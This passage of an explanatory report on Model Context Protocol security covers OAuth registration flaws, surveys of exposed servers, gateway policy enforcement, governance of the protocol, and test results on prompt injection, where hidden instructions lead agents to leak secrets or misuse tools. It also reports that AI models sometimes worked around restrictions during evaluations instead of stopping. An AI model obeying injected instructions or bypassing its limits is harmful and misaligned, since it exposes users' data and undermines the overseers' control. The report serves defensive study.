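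The new method also exposes the authorisation server to SSRF, because the server downloads a document from an address that a stranger supplies. Carleton and Parecki warn developers to check the address first. Many MCP server developers have failed to make this check in their own tools, so a careless switch to CIMD could replace one flaw with another.

### Registration flaws at 115 of 119 servers

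In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each an opening message, and 7,973 replied as working MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.6%) required no authentication, 2,312 used fixed keys or tokens, and 2,428 used OAuth.

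The researchers tested far fewer servers for registration flaws. They began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised DCR, because their software could register with these automatically. They then tested the 119 that remained after removing 387 duplicates and hundreds of servers they could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls.

The researchers connected to each server from Visual Studio Code and used software to examine the login traffic for nine types of flaw. For some flaws, the software also sent altered requests, such as one to register a hostile redirect address. The researchers checked all 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54. They used their own accounts and did not complete attacks that would have exposed other people's data.

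Anyone could register any redirect address at 114 of the 119 servers. Twelve servers accepted client IDs that nobody had registered. At least one of these problems affected 115 servers, which gives the widely quoted figure of 96.6%.

The researchers chose only servers that support DCR, so that figure applies only to those servers. The 115 servers are less than 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey. The true share with registration flaws is probably much higher, because the researchers could not test most of the others. But the servers with strict company controls may also have been stricter about registration, so the 119 may be worse than average even among servers that use DCR.

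Most of these servers may have been following the specification. It lets an authorisation server set its own registration policy and accept any redirect address that uses HTTPS, so a server could comply and still fail the main test. This suggests that the fault was largely in the specification's design, which a new version can address.

Carelessness better explains some of the other results. MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, but 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins without it or with a weaker form. The problem also occurs outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, in which 43% of the ordinary OAuth services that supported PKCE could be made to weaken it. The two studies tested different kinds of service, so their results are only roughly comparable.

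### What strangers could reach

*Exposed by Design* reports four scans from July 2026, in which Padilla confirmed 640 public MCP servers and tested 414 of them in detail. Of the 414, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of those 380 used fixed keys or tokens instead, so the share with no authentication was lower. Padilla counted servers that required no credentials in only one scan, which found 106 among 464 (23%).

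The 91.8% figure also probably understates the use of OAuth. Padilla confirmed only servers that replied successfully to an opening message, and excluded those that refused it for lack of credentials. A server that requires an OAuth token for every request would refuse that message, so the method tends to leave out the best-protected servers.

Across the 640 open servers, Padilla found 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring credentials. An attacker might be able to use such a tool to take over the machine. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent only harmless test commands, so some of the tools may have been confined to a sandbox.

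Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone search more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use.

The two studies' figures for servers without authentication, 41% and 23%, are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of network address and port, so they could have counted a service more than once if it ran at several addresses. Padilla drew on a wider range of sources, including catalogues of MCP servers. Neither could examine servers on private company networks.

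A hosting company can protect many servers at once. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted by Smithery allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts all its hosted servers behind a single authorisation server, so their developers do not have to set one up. The 35% seems to be only seven of about 20 servers, but the Smithery result follows from how its platform works.

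### A year's notice

The July 2026 version deprecated DCR, so new software should not use it and existing software should switch. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells clients to use a pre-registered ID if they have one, then CIMD, and DCR only if the authorisation server does not support CIMD. If none of these is available, the client asks the user to enter the details.

Under the twelve-month notice policy introduced in the same version, DCR could be removed no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026). By then it would have been part of MCP for 28 months, the last 20 of them after the maintainers recommended its replacement.

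The maintainers chose a year's notice to give SDK developers time to support a replacement and everyone else time to adopt it. They may keep a deprecated feature for longer, and an SDK can keep supporting it for people who use an older version of the protocol. They can shorten the notice to 90 days only if there is no way to make the feature safe and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory. DCR would probably not qualify, because an authorisation server can protect itself by restricting redirect addresses.

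The main official SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers whose programs use them. The Model Context Protocol policy acknowledges that developers who do not use these SDKs or read the list of changes will get no warning. The project has no shared data on how many people use each feature. By contrast, when Google removed old browser plug-ins, it could see how often Chrome users launched them.

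### Whether the repair reaches old servers

On an optimistic reading, one new version of the specification can correct the whole ecosystem. Carleton and Parecki observe that there are far fewer MCP clients than servers. If the makers of a few popular hosts add a check to their clients, most users may get it in a routine update, even if they connect to thousands of different servers. The maintainers have also shown they can remove a feature quickly. In March 2025 they added a way to send several messages in one batch, and they dropped it in June, before the notice policy existed.

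But even if every honest client switched to CIMD, an attacker could still use DCR to register with any authorisation server that offered it. Users would remain at risk until the server's operator turned DCR off or restricted the redirect addresses. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, a plan for the code-hosting company's own MCP server, would add CIMD but keep DCR for existing clients. This should reduce the number of stored registrations, but it would not by itself stop attackers from using DCR.

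Server developers seem slow to adopt rule changes. WorkOS (2026) says that many still do not check whether a token was meant for their server, although MCP has required this since June 2025. WorkOS gives no figures, and it sells login services, so it has an interest in selling a solution. But its account is consistent with the slow spread of HTTPS, which Bucknall and colleagues offer as a warning to MCP's developers.

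Old servers may also disappear before anyone repairs them. Padilla found that 41.6% of all the servers disappeared within three days, though some may only have moved to a new address. If new servers use CIMD, this turnover could remove much of the problem. But only 9 of the 41 servers (22%) that Padilla rated as critical risks disappeared in that time, so the most dangerous ones may last longer than the rest.

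None of these studies can show whether the new rules are working, because none tested registration on the same servers before and after a change. A second survey of new servers would not settle this either. If all 115 flawed servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample stayed online unrepaired and developers launched 168 new servers without the flaw, the share with the flaw would fall from 96.6% to 40%, but every user of the original 115 would still be at risk.

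Researchers would need to return to the same servers every few months and record which had been repaired, which had closed and which still accepted any redirect address. They would also need each server's launch date and the MCP version it supports. If most of the old servers were repaired within a year of the July 2026 release, that would be good evidence that revising a common standard can correct its earlier mistakes. If the improvement came almost entirely from new servers, the weakness could remain until the old servers close.

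The number of users also matters, since fixing one popular server may protect more people than fixing a hundred obscure ones. The companies that make the main hosts are best placed to supply this information, because their software can record whether each connection used CIMD or DCR. They could publish the totals without naming users. The maintainers could then estimate in July 2027 how many connections would fail if they removed DCR.

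## Gateways that control what agents may do

A company can control which calls its agents make, even though it cannot repair every old MCP server they might contact. Cloud providers now offer gateways for this purpose, and in some simulated tests strict rules on tool calls stopped nearly all attacks with little loss of useful work. But a gateway's rules don't affect calls that bypass it, and a gateway that holds the passwords to many services is an attractive target for attackers.

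### What companies have deployed

In the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026), a plan for testing whether different companies' products work together, an MCP gateway acts as a server to the agents' clients and as a client to the real servers. An agent can then connect to one address instead of dozens, and the gateway determines which tools the agent finds there.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway in its AgentCore service. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that AgentCore checks permissions using rules written in Cedar, a policy language, and keeps records in CloudTrail, AWS's audit service. Microsoft's platform for building agents, Foundry, has a "toolbox" that puts many tools behind a single Model Context Protocol (MCP) address. In a statement that the MCP project published in July 2026, Microsoft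 said the toolbox centralises governance, identity and monitoring.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which Alibaba Cloud runs for its customers. The system identifies the caller, checks which tools the caller may use, and logs in to the server on the caller's behalf. It also translates MCP calls into the formats of older web services, so the same rules can cover services whose developers have never adopted MCP.

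### Deciding which servers staff may use

Under MCP's usual OAuth rules, each employee approves each server separately. The company has no central record of these approvals and cannot easily stop someone from connecting a personal account to a work tool. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an optional extension that became stable in June 2026, moves these approvals to the company's identity provider, the system its staff use to log in.

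Suppose a company uses the identity provider Okta and wants only its designers to use Figma's MCP server. When a designer logs in to Claude with a work account, Claude requests permission from Okta to use that server. Okta checks the designer's groups and roles and issues a signed grant valid only for Figma. It would not issue one to an accountant. Claude then exchanges the designer's grant for an access token from Figma's authorisation server, without showing the designer a consent screen.

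The identity provider controls access to the server but does not see what the agent does there. MLOps Community's *MCP 2026–07–28* explains that the provider never handles the MCP traffic, and in Anthropic's description, Claude sends its tool calls straight to the server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an administrator can limit the token's permissions. But a gateway or the server has to enforce any rule about a particular call, such as a limit on the size of a payment.

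EMA also works only if the identity provider, the client and the server all support it. In its launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies with compatible servers, including Atlassian and Figma. For any other server, a company still needs individual approvals or a gateway.

### A bank transfer through a gateway

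Suppose Maria, who works in accounts, asks an agent to pay a supplier £4,800.50. Her company lets accounts staff make transfers of up to £5,000 without further approval. The agent's client sends this message to the gateway (some version details are left out of the body):

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_transfer
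Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_transfer",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Northgate Supplies",
      "amount": 4800.50
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway could handle it as follows:

1. It checks the access token and finds that the request comes from Maria's agent.
2. It reads the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which show a call to the tool `create_transfer`.
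3. It looks up who may use that tool. If Maria worked in marketing, it would refuse the call here without opening the body.
4. It opens the body and checks that the amount is no more than £5,000.
5. It records the time, user, tool, payee, amount and decision.
6. It forwards the call to the bank's server, or returns an error if any check failed.

Before July 2026, a gateway had to open the body of a request even to find the tool's name. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute. Such rules were so hard to enforce that nobody wrote them in most cases Körbächer had seen. Ordinary web equipment can now enforce them by reading the headers.

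The headers normally leave out the tool's arguments, so a gateway that read only the headers would treat a transfer of £5 and one of £5 million alike. However, a server's developer can mark an argument so that clients copy it into a separate header, such as `Mcp-Param-Amount`. The Model Context Protocol specification allows this for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for the number type that includes decimals. For clients to copy an amount such as 4800.50, the developer of the bank's server would have to change the tool to take the amount in pence or as text. The company that runs the gateway cannot count on that, because the server's developer decides.

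Header rules are also reliable only if the server rejects requests whose headers and body differ. Older versions of MCP do not require that check, so the specification advises gateways that enforce header rules to reject requests made under those versions, which could block many legitimate users. Li and colleagues cite a count in which more than half of MCP clients supported only MCP's original, now deprecated, way of sending messages over HTTP. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec*, a copy of an AWS post, AgentCore treats a request with no version header as following the March 2025 version. A gateway that serves older clients therefore has to read the body to apply its rules safely.

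Körbächer warns that encoding can also cause a header rule to fail. Clients must encode header values that contain certain characters, such as the "ã" in São Paulo, so a rule that looks for the plain name will miss the encoded version. A gateway that blocks only listed values would then let the request through, while one that allows only listed values would refuse it, which is inconvenient but safer.

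*The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, from Tigera, which sells network security software, points out that the new headers do not identify the caller, establish whether the call is allowed or leave a record of it. In the example, the gateway gets Maria's identity from the access token. It may store the result of the token check to save time, but if it does so for 60 seconds, a cancelled token could keep working for up to a minute.

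### How well the rules work in tests

AgentDojo is a set of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. *Progent* (2025) used it to test a system that lets agents use harmless read-only tools freely. A language model writes further rules for each task, and ordinary software checks every call against the rules.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites revised figures for Progent with GPT-4o, an older model. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. During attacks it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because the agent no longer did what the attacker wanted.

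*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that crafted inputs led to malicious tool calls in 98% of cases. It also found that when the system enforced its rules and told the model why a call was refused, the model completed more of the intended tasks than it did under attack without the rules.

These results support strict checks, but the checks do not have to be in a shared gateway. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, enforced the same eight requirements, such as tying each permission to a particular user, in two designs. A central program made all the checks in the first design, while a gateway and the server divided them in the second. Both designs blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows, which suggests that what the system checks matters more than whether one program does all the checking.

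Liu also ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Without controls, a DeepSeek model carried out four of the attackers' goals, while both designs blocked every call the attackers wanted. But Liu based the permissions on a reference solution to each task, so the controls could also block other reasonable ways to do the task. A company would not have a reference solution for every employee request, so it would have to write broader rules, which might let more attacks through.

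*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways that companies already use, mostly with their default settings. Four were "flattened" gateways, which show the model every available tool at once. The other three were "hierarchical" gateways, which let the model search for tools and show it only the tools it finds. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

| Gateway | Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
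|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentCore | Flattened | 85.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Agentgateway | Flattened | 86.7% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| LiteLLM | Flattened | 87.3% | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| Lunar MCPX | Flattened | 89.3% | 42.7% | 47.3% |
| Enkrypt | Hierarchical | 86.7% | 46.7% | 38.0% |
| Strata | Hierarchical | 82.0% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| Bifrost | Hierarchical | 86.7% | 45.3% | 21.3% |

A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the user's own request, while an indirect attack puts it in a tool or in the data a tool returns. On average, indirect attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time through flattened gateways and 30.9% through hierarchical ones. Nearly all of this difference came from attacks hidden in tools, since a model shown fewer tools is less likely to be shown a malicious one. The two designs did about equally well against instructions hidden in returned data.

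Hierarchical gateways also handled large numbers of tools better. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the text the model had to process at each step rose from about 8,300 to 233,300 tokens (short pieces of text) with flattened gateways, but only from 9,100 to 12,600 with hierarchical ones. With the weaker GPT-5.1, however, agents completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks through hierarchical gateways, compared with 75.3% through flattened ones, and some attacks failed only because the agent could no longer do much.

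These figures show that installing a gateway with its default settings is not enough, since attackers still succeeded in between a fifth and a half of the indirect attacks. They do not show how much safety a gateway adds, because the comparison did not include agents without one. They also give little evidence of how well the gateways would work with strict access rules like Progent's.

### Secrets sent to approved destinations

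Even a strict rule may check the wrong thing. Singh and Srinivasa gave agents tasks such as uploading a status report to an approved service, with a hidden instruction to include a secret. They ran 30 tasks, 12 of them harmless, twice each under several combinations of controls.

A sandbox that blocked network access prevented all the measured harm, but agents completed only 12 of the 24 harmless runs because they could no longer upload anything. The researchers then let a trusted program outside the sandbox deliver requests to approved destinations. This restored the uploads, but the program also delivered the secrets, because it checked only where each request was going.

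Next, they made the program check the contents of requests for secrets. It refused any request that contained a full line from a sensitive file, and agents could again complete all the harmless tasks. Two attacks still got through by sending only the secret value, without the rest of its line. In a separate, much smaller test, the program accepted only one exact text. This stopped both attacks, but the program also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting until the researchers made the rule ignore such differences. All these tests used a single model and tasks the researchers wrote, so they show that the failures can happen but not how common they are.

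The bank transfer has the same weakness. If the payment tool has a reference field, a hijacked agent could put a stolen password in it and pay £1 to an approved supplier whose account the attacker controls. The payment would pass the gateway's checks because the user is authorised, the payee is approved and the amount is small.

An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. In one AgentDojo task that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular business to the user. The recommendation appears in the agent's final answer, so rules on tool calls never apply to it.

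### The missing evidence from real companies

All of these results come from simulated tasks. Li and colleagues' main results for Alibaba Cloud's gateway measure speed, cost and how well it finds the right tools, not how many attacks it stopped. AWS's and Microsoft's statements for the July 2026 release describe features but give no security results.

For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues interviewed 20 people at eight internet and financial companies because they had found little research based on real use of MCP. All 20 considered MCP critical to their work, but interviews cannot show whether a gateway reduced the number of successful attacks.

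A company could learn more by introducing a gateway to some teams before others and comparing how many incidents each group has. It would also need to count how often the gateway refused legitimate calls, since too many refusals give staff a reason to bypass it.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

Anderson's reference monitor has to check every request. An MCP gateway checks only the calls that reach it, and an agent can act in several other ways:

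- A local MCP server's messages have no HTTP headers and may never leave the user's computer.
- An agent that can run shell commands can contact a bank's ordinary web service directly, using a password stored on the computer.
- An agent that controls a browser can fill in a transfer form on the bank's website while the user is logged in.
- An employee can connect an agent that the company has never registered to a remote server, using a personal account.

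Kale cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Zhou and colleagues found that many public servers require no authentication, so an unregistered agent could use them without involving its company's identity system. Server counts give only a rough idea of the problem, because they don't measure what share of a company's tool calls bypass its gateway. A company could estimate that share for its own servers by comparing their logs with the gateway's, since any call that appears only in a server's log must have bypassed the gateway.

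A company has to block routes that bypass the gateway, because agents do not always follow rules about which routes to use. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use instead of stopping. The company can set its servers to accept calls only from the gateway, keep passwords off the agent's computer and run the agent in a sandbox that can reach only the gateway. These measures work well for a company's own database, but a public bank website will still accept anyone who logs in.

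### Checks that remain with the server and the host

In September 2026 Kale argued that the new version of MCP moves security duties from the protocol towards endpoints and developers. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls may give the agent a "handle", a piece of text that refers to the saved information. The agent includes the handle in its next call.

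Suppose the bank's server saves Maria's unfinished transfer under the handle `draft-8841`. The handle becomes part of the conversation, where a prompt injection could make the agent reveal it. If the server accepts the handle from anyone, an attacker who has it can change the payee. A gateway can check that the attacker has a valid account and is allowed to edit drafts, but it usually cannot determine who owns this one.

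Kale is also concerned about MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers send small web pages for the host to display. An attacker could use one tool to store harmful code that runs when another user opens the page. The host shows such pages in a sandbox, which limits the damage, but the gateway may have passed the page along as an ordinary result.

Körbächer is more optimistic about the same changes, because a server can now check and record saved information that used to be hidden in a session. Körbächer still agrees with Kale that having a handle should not be enough to use it, and that the server should check on every call whether the handle belongs to the caller.

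Both views fit the end-to-end argument. The July 2026 version made it easier for a gateway to enforce rules about users and tools, but only the server can determine who owns a draft, and only the host can safely display a page. A planted prompt becomes a stolen credential, as the headline of Kale's article describes, only if the server treats the handle as proof of permission.

### Keeping a reliable record

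A gateway can record every call that passes through it, but MCP does little to make that record trustworthy. In June 2026 Kang and Diponegoro compared five agent protocols against six requirements for governing groups of agents. They rated support for audit as "partial" in MCP and absent in A2A. MCP's tool calls produce structured results that a company can store, but the protocol does not define a log that would reveal tampering, or guarantee that someone could later reconstruct what happened.

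This is a demanding standard because its purpose was to test whether groups of agents could make collective decisions that others could check. An ordinary log may be enough for a company that only needs to find out who made a payment. The assessment covered the November 2025 version of MCP, and the July 2026 version has since changed what is available.

MCP now has standard fields for a tracking number that follows a request from the host through the gateway to the server, so an investigator can match the records from all three. The July version deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to clients, but the feature will keep working for at least a year. MLOps Community lists the replacements as a program's standard error output and OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for collecting monitoring data.

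Deprecating the Logging feature does not make audits much harder, because a server's log messages were never independent evidence of what it did. But companies do have to set up their own records outside the protocol. A gateway could make its log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. Later changes or deletions could then be detected, provided someone kept a copy of the latest code where the attacker could not reach it. The log also needs to include the important arguments. A record based only on headers would show that Maria's agent made a transfer, but not how much it sent or to whom.

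### When the gateway itself fails

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway for AI models and MCP tools. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python registry PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both versions had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, which is part of the gateway. The code was designed to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machine it ran on and send them to the attackers.

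LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used stolen credentials to upload the malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says they were blocked at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed or updated the package before 16:00 to check their systems. People who used the project's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with fixed versions of its components, were unaffected. In a later update, LiteLLM said its team and an outside company had found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

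The attack exposes a conflict between two of Anderson's conditions. Giving the agents' passwords to the gateway helps ensure that it checks every call, but whoever takes over the gateway may get all the passwords at once. The company can reduce the damage by giving the gateway short-lived tokens that each work on only one server, and by requiring Maria to confirm large payments on her own device. It can also wait before installing new versions, as npm's users now often do, but this delays security fixes such as the one LiteLLM needed soon after the attack for the flaw that OX reported.

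Anderson also wanted the checking mechanism to be small enough to test completely. Because there were only eight requirements, Liu could examine the effect of individual checks in 16 further experiments. Commercial gateways do much more than check permissions. Alibaba Cloud's gateway also translates protocols, recommends tools and directs traffic. Gateways can also store lists of tools to save time, but Körbächer warns that one malicious description in a shared list could reach every client until the list expires. Developers could keep the access checks in a small separate program, so that a mistake in another feature would be less likely to disable the checks.

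A shared control can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st value when only 20 were available, and because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines still needed repair by hand.

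A faulty gateway update could cut off all the agents' tools, though it would not usually crash their computers. Even a gateway that worked 99.9% of the time would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year. A second copy would fail too if it installed the same bad update, so the company should update one and watch it before updating the other.

The company also has to decide what agents may do during an outage. If they can connect to servers directly, work continues without the gateway's checks, and an attacker has a reason to cause an outage. Otherwise, every task that needs a tool stops. The company could set a different rule for each tool, such as letting agents look up the weather directly but blocking payments until the gateway is working again.

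## Who governs the protocol

A company can set the rules of its own gateway, but other people write the specification that the gateway's messages follow. Two lead maintainers, who hold the role for life, have the final say over MCP. A foundation has hosted the protocol since December 2025, and eight American companies hold all but one of the seats on its board. Several of these companies also run products that can watch or block agents' tool calls, which writing a specification doesn't let anyone do.

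### The move to a foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation opened on 9 December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation, with its own members and board. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent framework called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a developer who thought MCP was too young and unstable to build a foundation around.

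Influence depends on membership level. For organisations already in the Linux Foundation, platinum membership costs $350,000, according to the Agentic AI Foundation membership page, and comes with a seat on the governing board. The charter allows only eight platinum members, and the same eight have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect one board member between them. Silver members, who pay $5,000 to $75,000 depending on their size, have no seat, and neither do associate members, which are non-profits, universities and government bodies that join free.

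The platinum members also appoint all eight members of the technical committee, which reviews new projects. Anthropic's representative is the chair and Microsoft's is the co-chair. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), whose author chairs the governing board and works for AWS.

For the first three years, platinum members that have contributed projects to the foundation can veto changes to its charter, new policies, new projects and any increase in the number of platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. If the period began at the foundation's launch, it will end in December 2028. The veto does not cover the wording of MCP's specification.

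By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), including A2A and two gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router. The four newest came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Chinese company Alibaba, whose OpenSandbox isolates the code that agents run. One foundation therefore hosts both the main protocols for agents and software that can restrict how agents use them. However, it hosts only the gateways' code, and the companies that install a gateway decide what it blocks.

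### Who can change the specification

The foundation's board controls its budget and decides which projects to accept, but MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the specification. Anyone can suggest a change through a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a process the project introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the project's *Contributor Ladder*, only members can open a pull request (a formal request to merge a change) on the specification itself. Becoming a member takes two to three months of regular contributions and the backing of existing members or maintainers.

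A group of eight core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. Two of them are lead maintainers: David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-created MCP, and Den Delimarsky, whose appointment the project announced in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The other co-creator, Justin Spahr-Summers, has stepped back. A lead maintainer can veto any decision, and can appoint or remove core maintainers. For example, one lead maintainer could block a proposal to make authorisation compulsory for remote servers even if all six of the non-lead members supported it.

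The lead maintainers are supposed to use these powers only when a governance decision is contested or the core maintainers cannot agree, and to explain their reasons publicly. If one leaves, the other chooses the successor. The rules allow the project to revoke a role for misconduct or long inactivity, but give no group the power to remove a lead maintainer.

Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to these rules. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, an amendment also needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. Bucknall and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the lead maintainers' power when they conclude that any decision to make the project more accountable rests with those two people. But the core maintainers' vote is a limited check, because the lead maintainers can dismiss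 them, and the core maintainers cannot start a reform that neither lead maintainer wants.

The project reserves no seats for companies. People join as individuals, and maintainers must put the project's interests before their employers'. One stated aim of the Model Context Protocol proposal that set up this system is to prevent capture by a single organisation. A core maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group must not work for the same organisation as either side. However, Bucknall and colleagues found that every lead and core maintainer worked for one of the eight platinum companies. Three of them also sat on the foundation's technical committee, and one of those three was on the foundation's board as well.

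### How other foundations share power

Bucknall and colleagues compared these arrangements with two other funds within the Linux Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular library for building AI models.

| | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
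| Platinum members | At most 8, with one board seat each | No cap, one board seat each | No cap, one board seat each |
| Board seats for gold members | 1 in total | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Other board seats | None | 2 committee chairs and 2 developers elected from its projects | 1 for associate members and 1 from the technical council |
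| Leadership of a main project | MCP: two lead maintainers for life | Kubernetes: seven people whom active contributors elect for two years | PyTorch: a lead maintainer whom a large majority of core maintainers can remove |

Platinum members hold eight of the nine seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. The CNCF's formula would give gold and silver members up to three seats each, and the foundation has enough of both to fill them. The eight platinum members would then hold 8 of 18 seats and could be outvoted. Nalley described the election of a gold representative as strengthening "inclusive, community-driven governance", but that representative has only one vote in nine and cannot decide much.

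The CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a core value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The charter reserves one advisory body for organisations that use CNCF software but don't sell it. Bucknall and colleagues found neither such a body nor a conflict-of-interest policy at the Agentic AI Foundation.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, has no members. Anyone can join a working group, and the chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people to hum. A committee of ten people appoints most of the leadership, usually for two years. The ten are drawn at random from volunteers who meet requirements such as having attended three of the last five meetings. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, a similar committee can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

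The IETF has critics too. Large companies pay staff to take part full-time "as individuals", so a company with enough staff can have a lot of influence without any formal votes. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of draft standards. Other critics say its confrontational culture keeps non-profit groups out. MCP also has a rule that people take part as individuals, and it has the same weakness. The main difference is that IETF participants can replace their leaders.

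### The case for a small group in charge

The foundation's supporters argue that rivals will not build on a standard that one of them owns. Manik Surtani, its technology chief, describes the foundation as a place where no single company controls the outcome. Nalley's main evidence is MCP Apps, the extension for showing small web pages inside a conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together, which Nalley says the move to neutral governance made possible.

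The timing makes it hard to judge whether transferring MCP to the foundation led competitors to cooperate. MCP Apps came out on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the foundation opened, but it built on work that OpenAI and outside developers had already done. OpenAI had also adopted MCP nine months before Anthropic transferred it. The transfer probably reassured other companies, but competitors were already cooperating without it. Critics can still object that eight companies control the foundation, even though no single company does.

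The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol value a coherent design. The project deliberately limits the number of core maintainers and hands work to other maintainers and working groups instead. A small group can act quickly, as this one did when it dropped a messaging feature three months after adding it.

The history of the internet gives this argument some support. In the 1980s international standards bodies developed a rival to the internet's protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). National delegations negotiated complete specifications before anyone had working software, and their compromises made the result so complex that it was hard to get programs from different developers to work together. The European Community and large companies such as IBM supported OSI, but by the early 1990s many of the committees writing it were organising their work by email over the internet's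 protocols.

OSI's failure is a warning against slow committees, but it doesn't justify appointing leaders for life. OSI lost to the IETF, which anyone could join and which insisted on working software.

Dissatisfied developers can also copy MCP under its open licence and develop their own version. Bucknall and colleagues think this is unlikely to work at MCP's present size, partly because the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the foundation.

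They worry most that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products, block features that would help competitors or reject a security measure their employers didn't want. They don't claim this has happened. They also concede that concentrated authority might make MCP safer, because a few people could put security first without having to persuade thousands of developers.

The maintainers' refusal to change how the SDKs launch local servers fits both views. Two people could have ordered the change, and no one could overrule them when they didn't. But a larger committee might well have made the same choice, since Microsoft and the developers of several other tools also considered the behaviour acceptable. Giving more seats to companies that build MCP software would not necessarily help the people who bear the risk. The CNCF's separate body for users is a better model for that.

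### Seeing traffic and cutting people off

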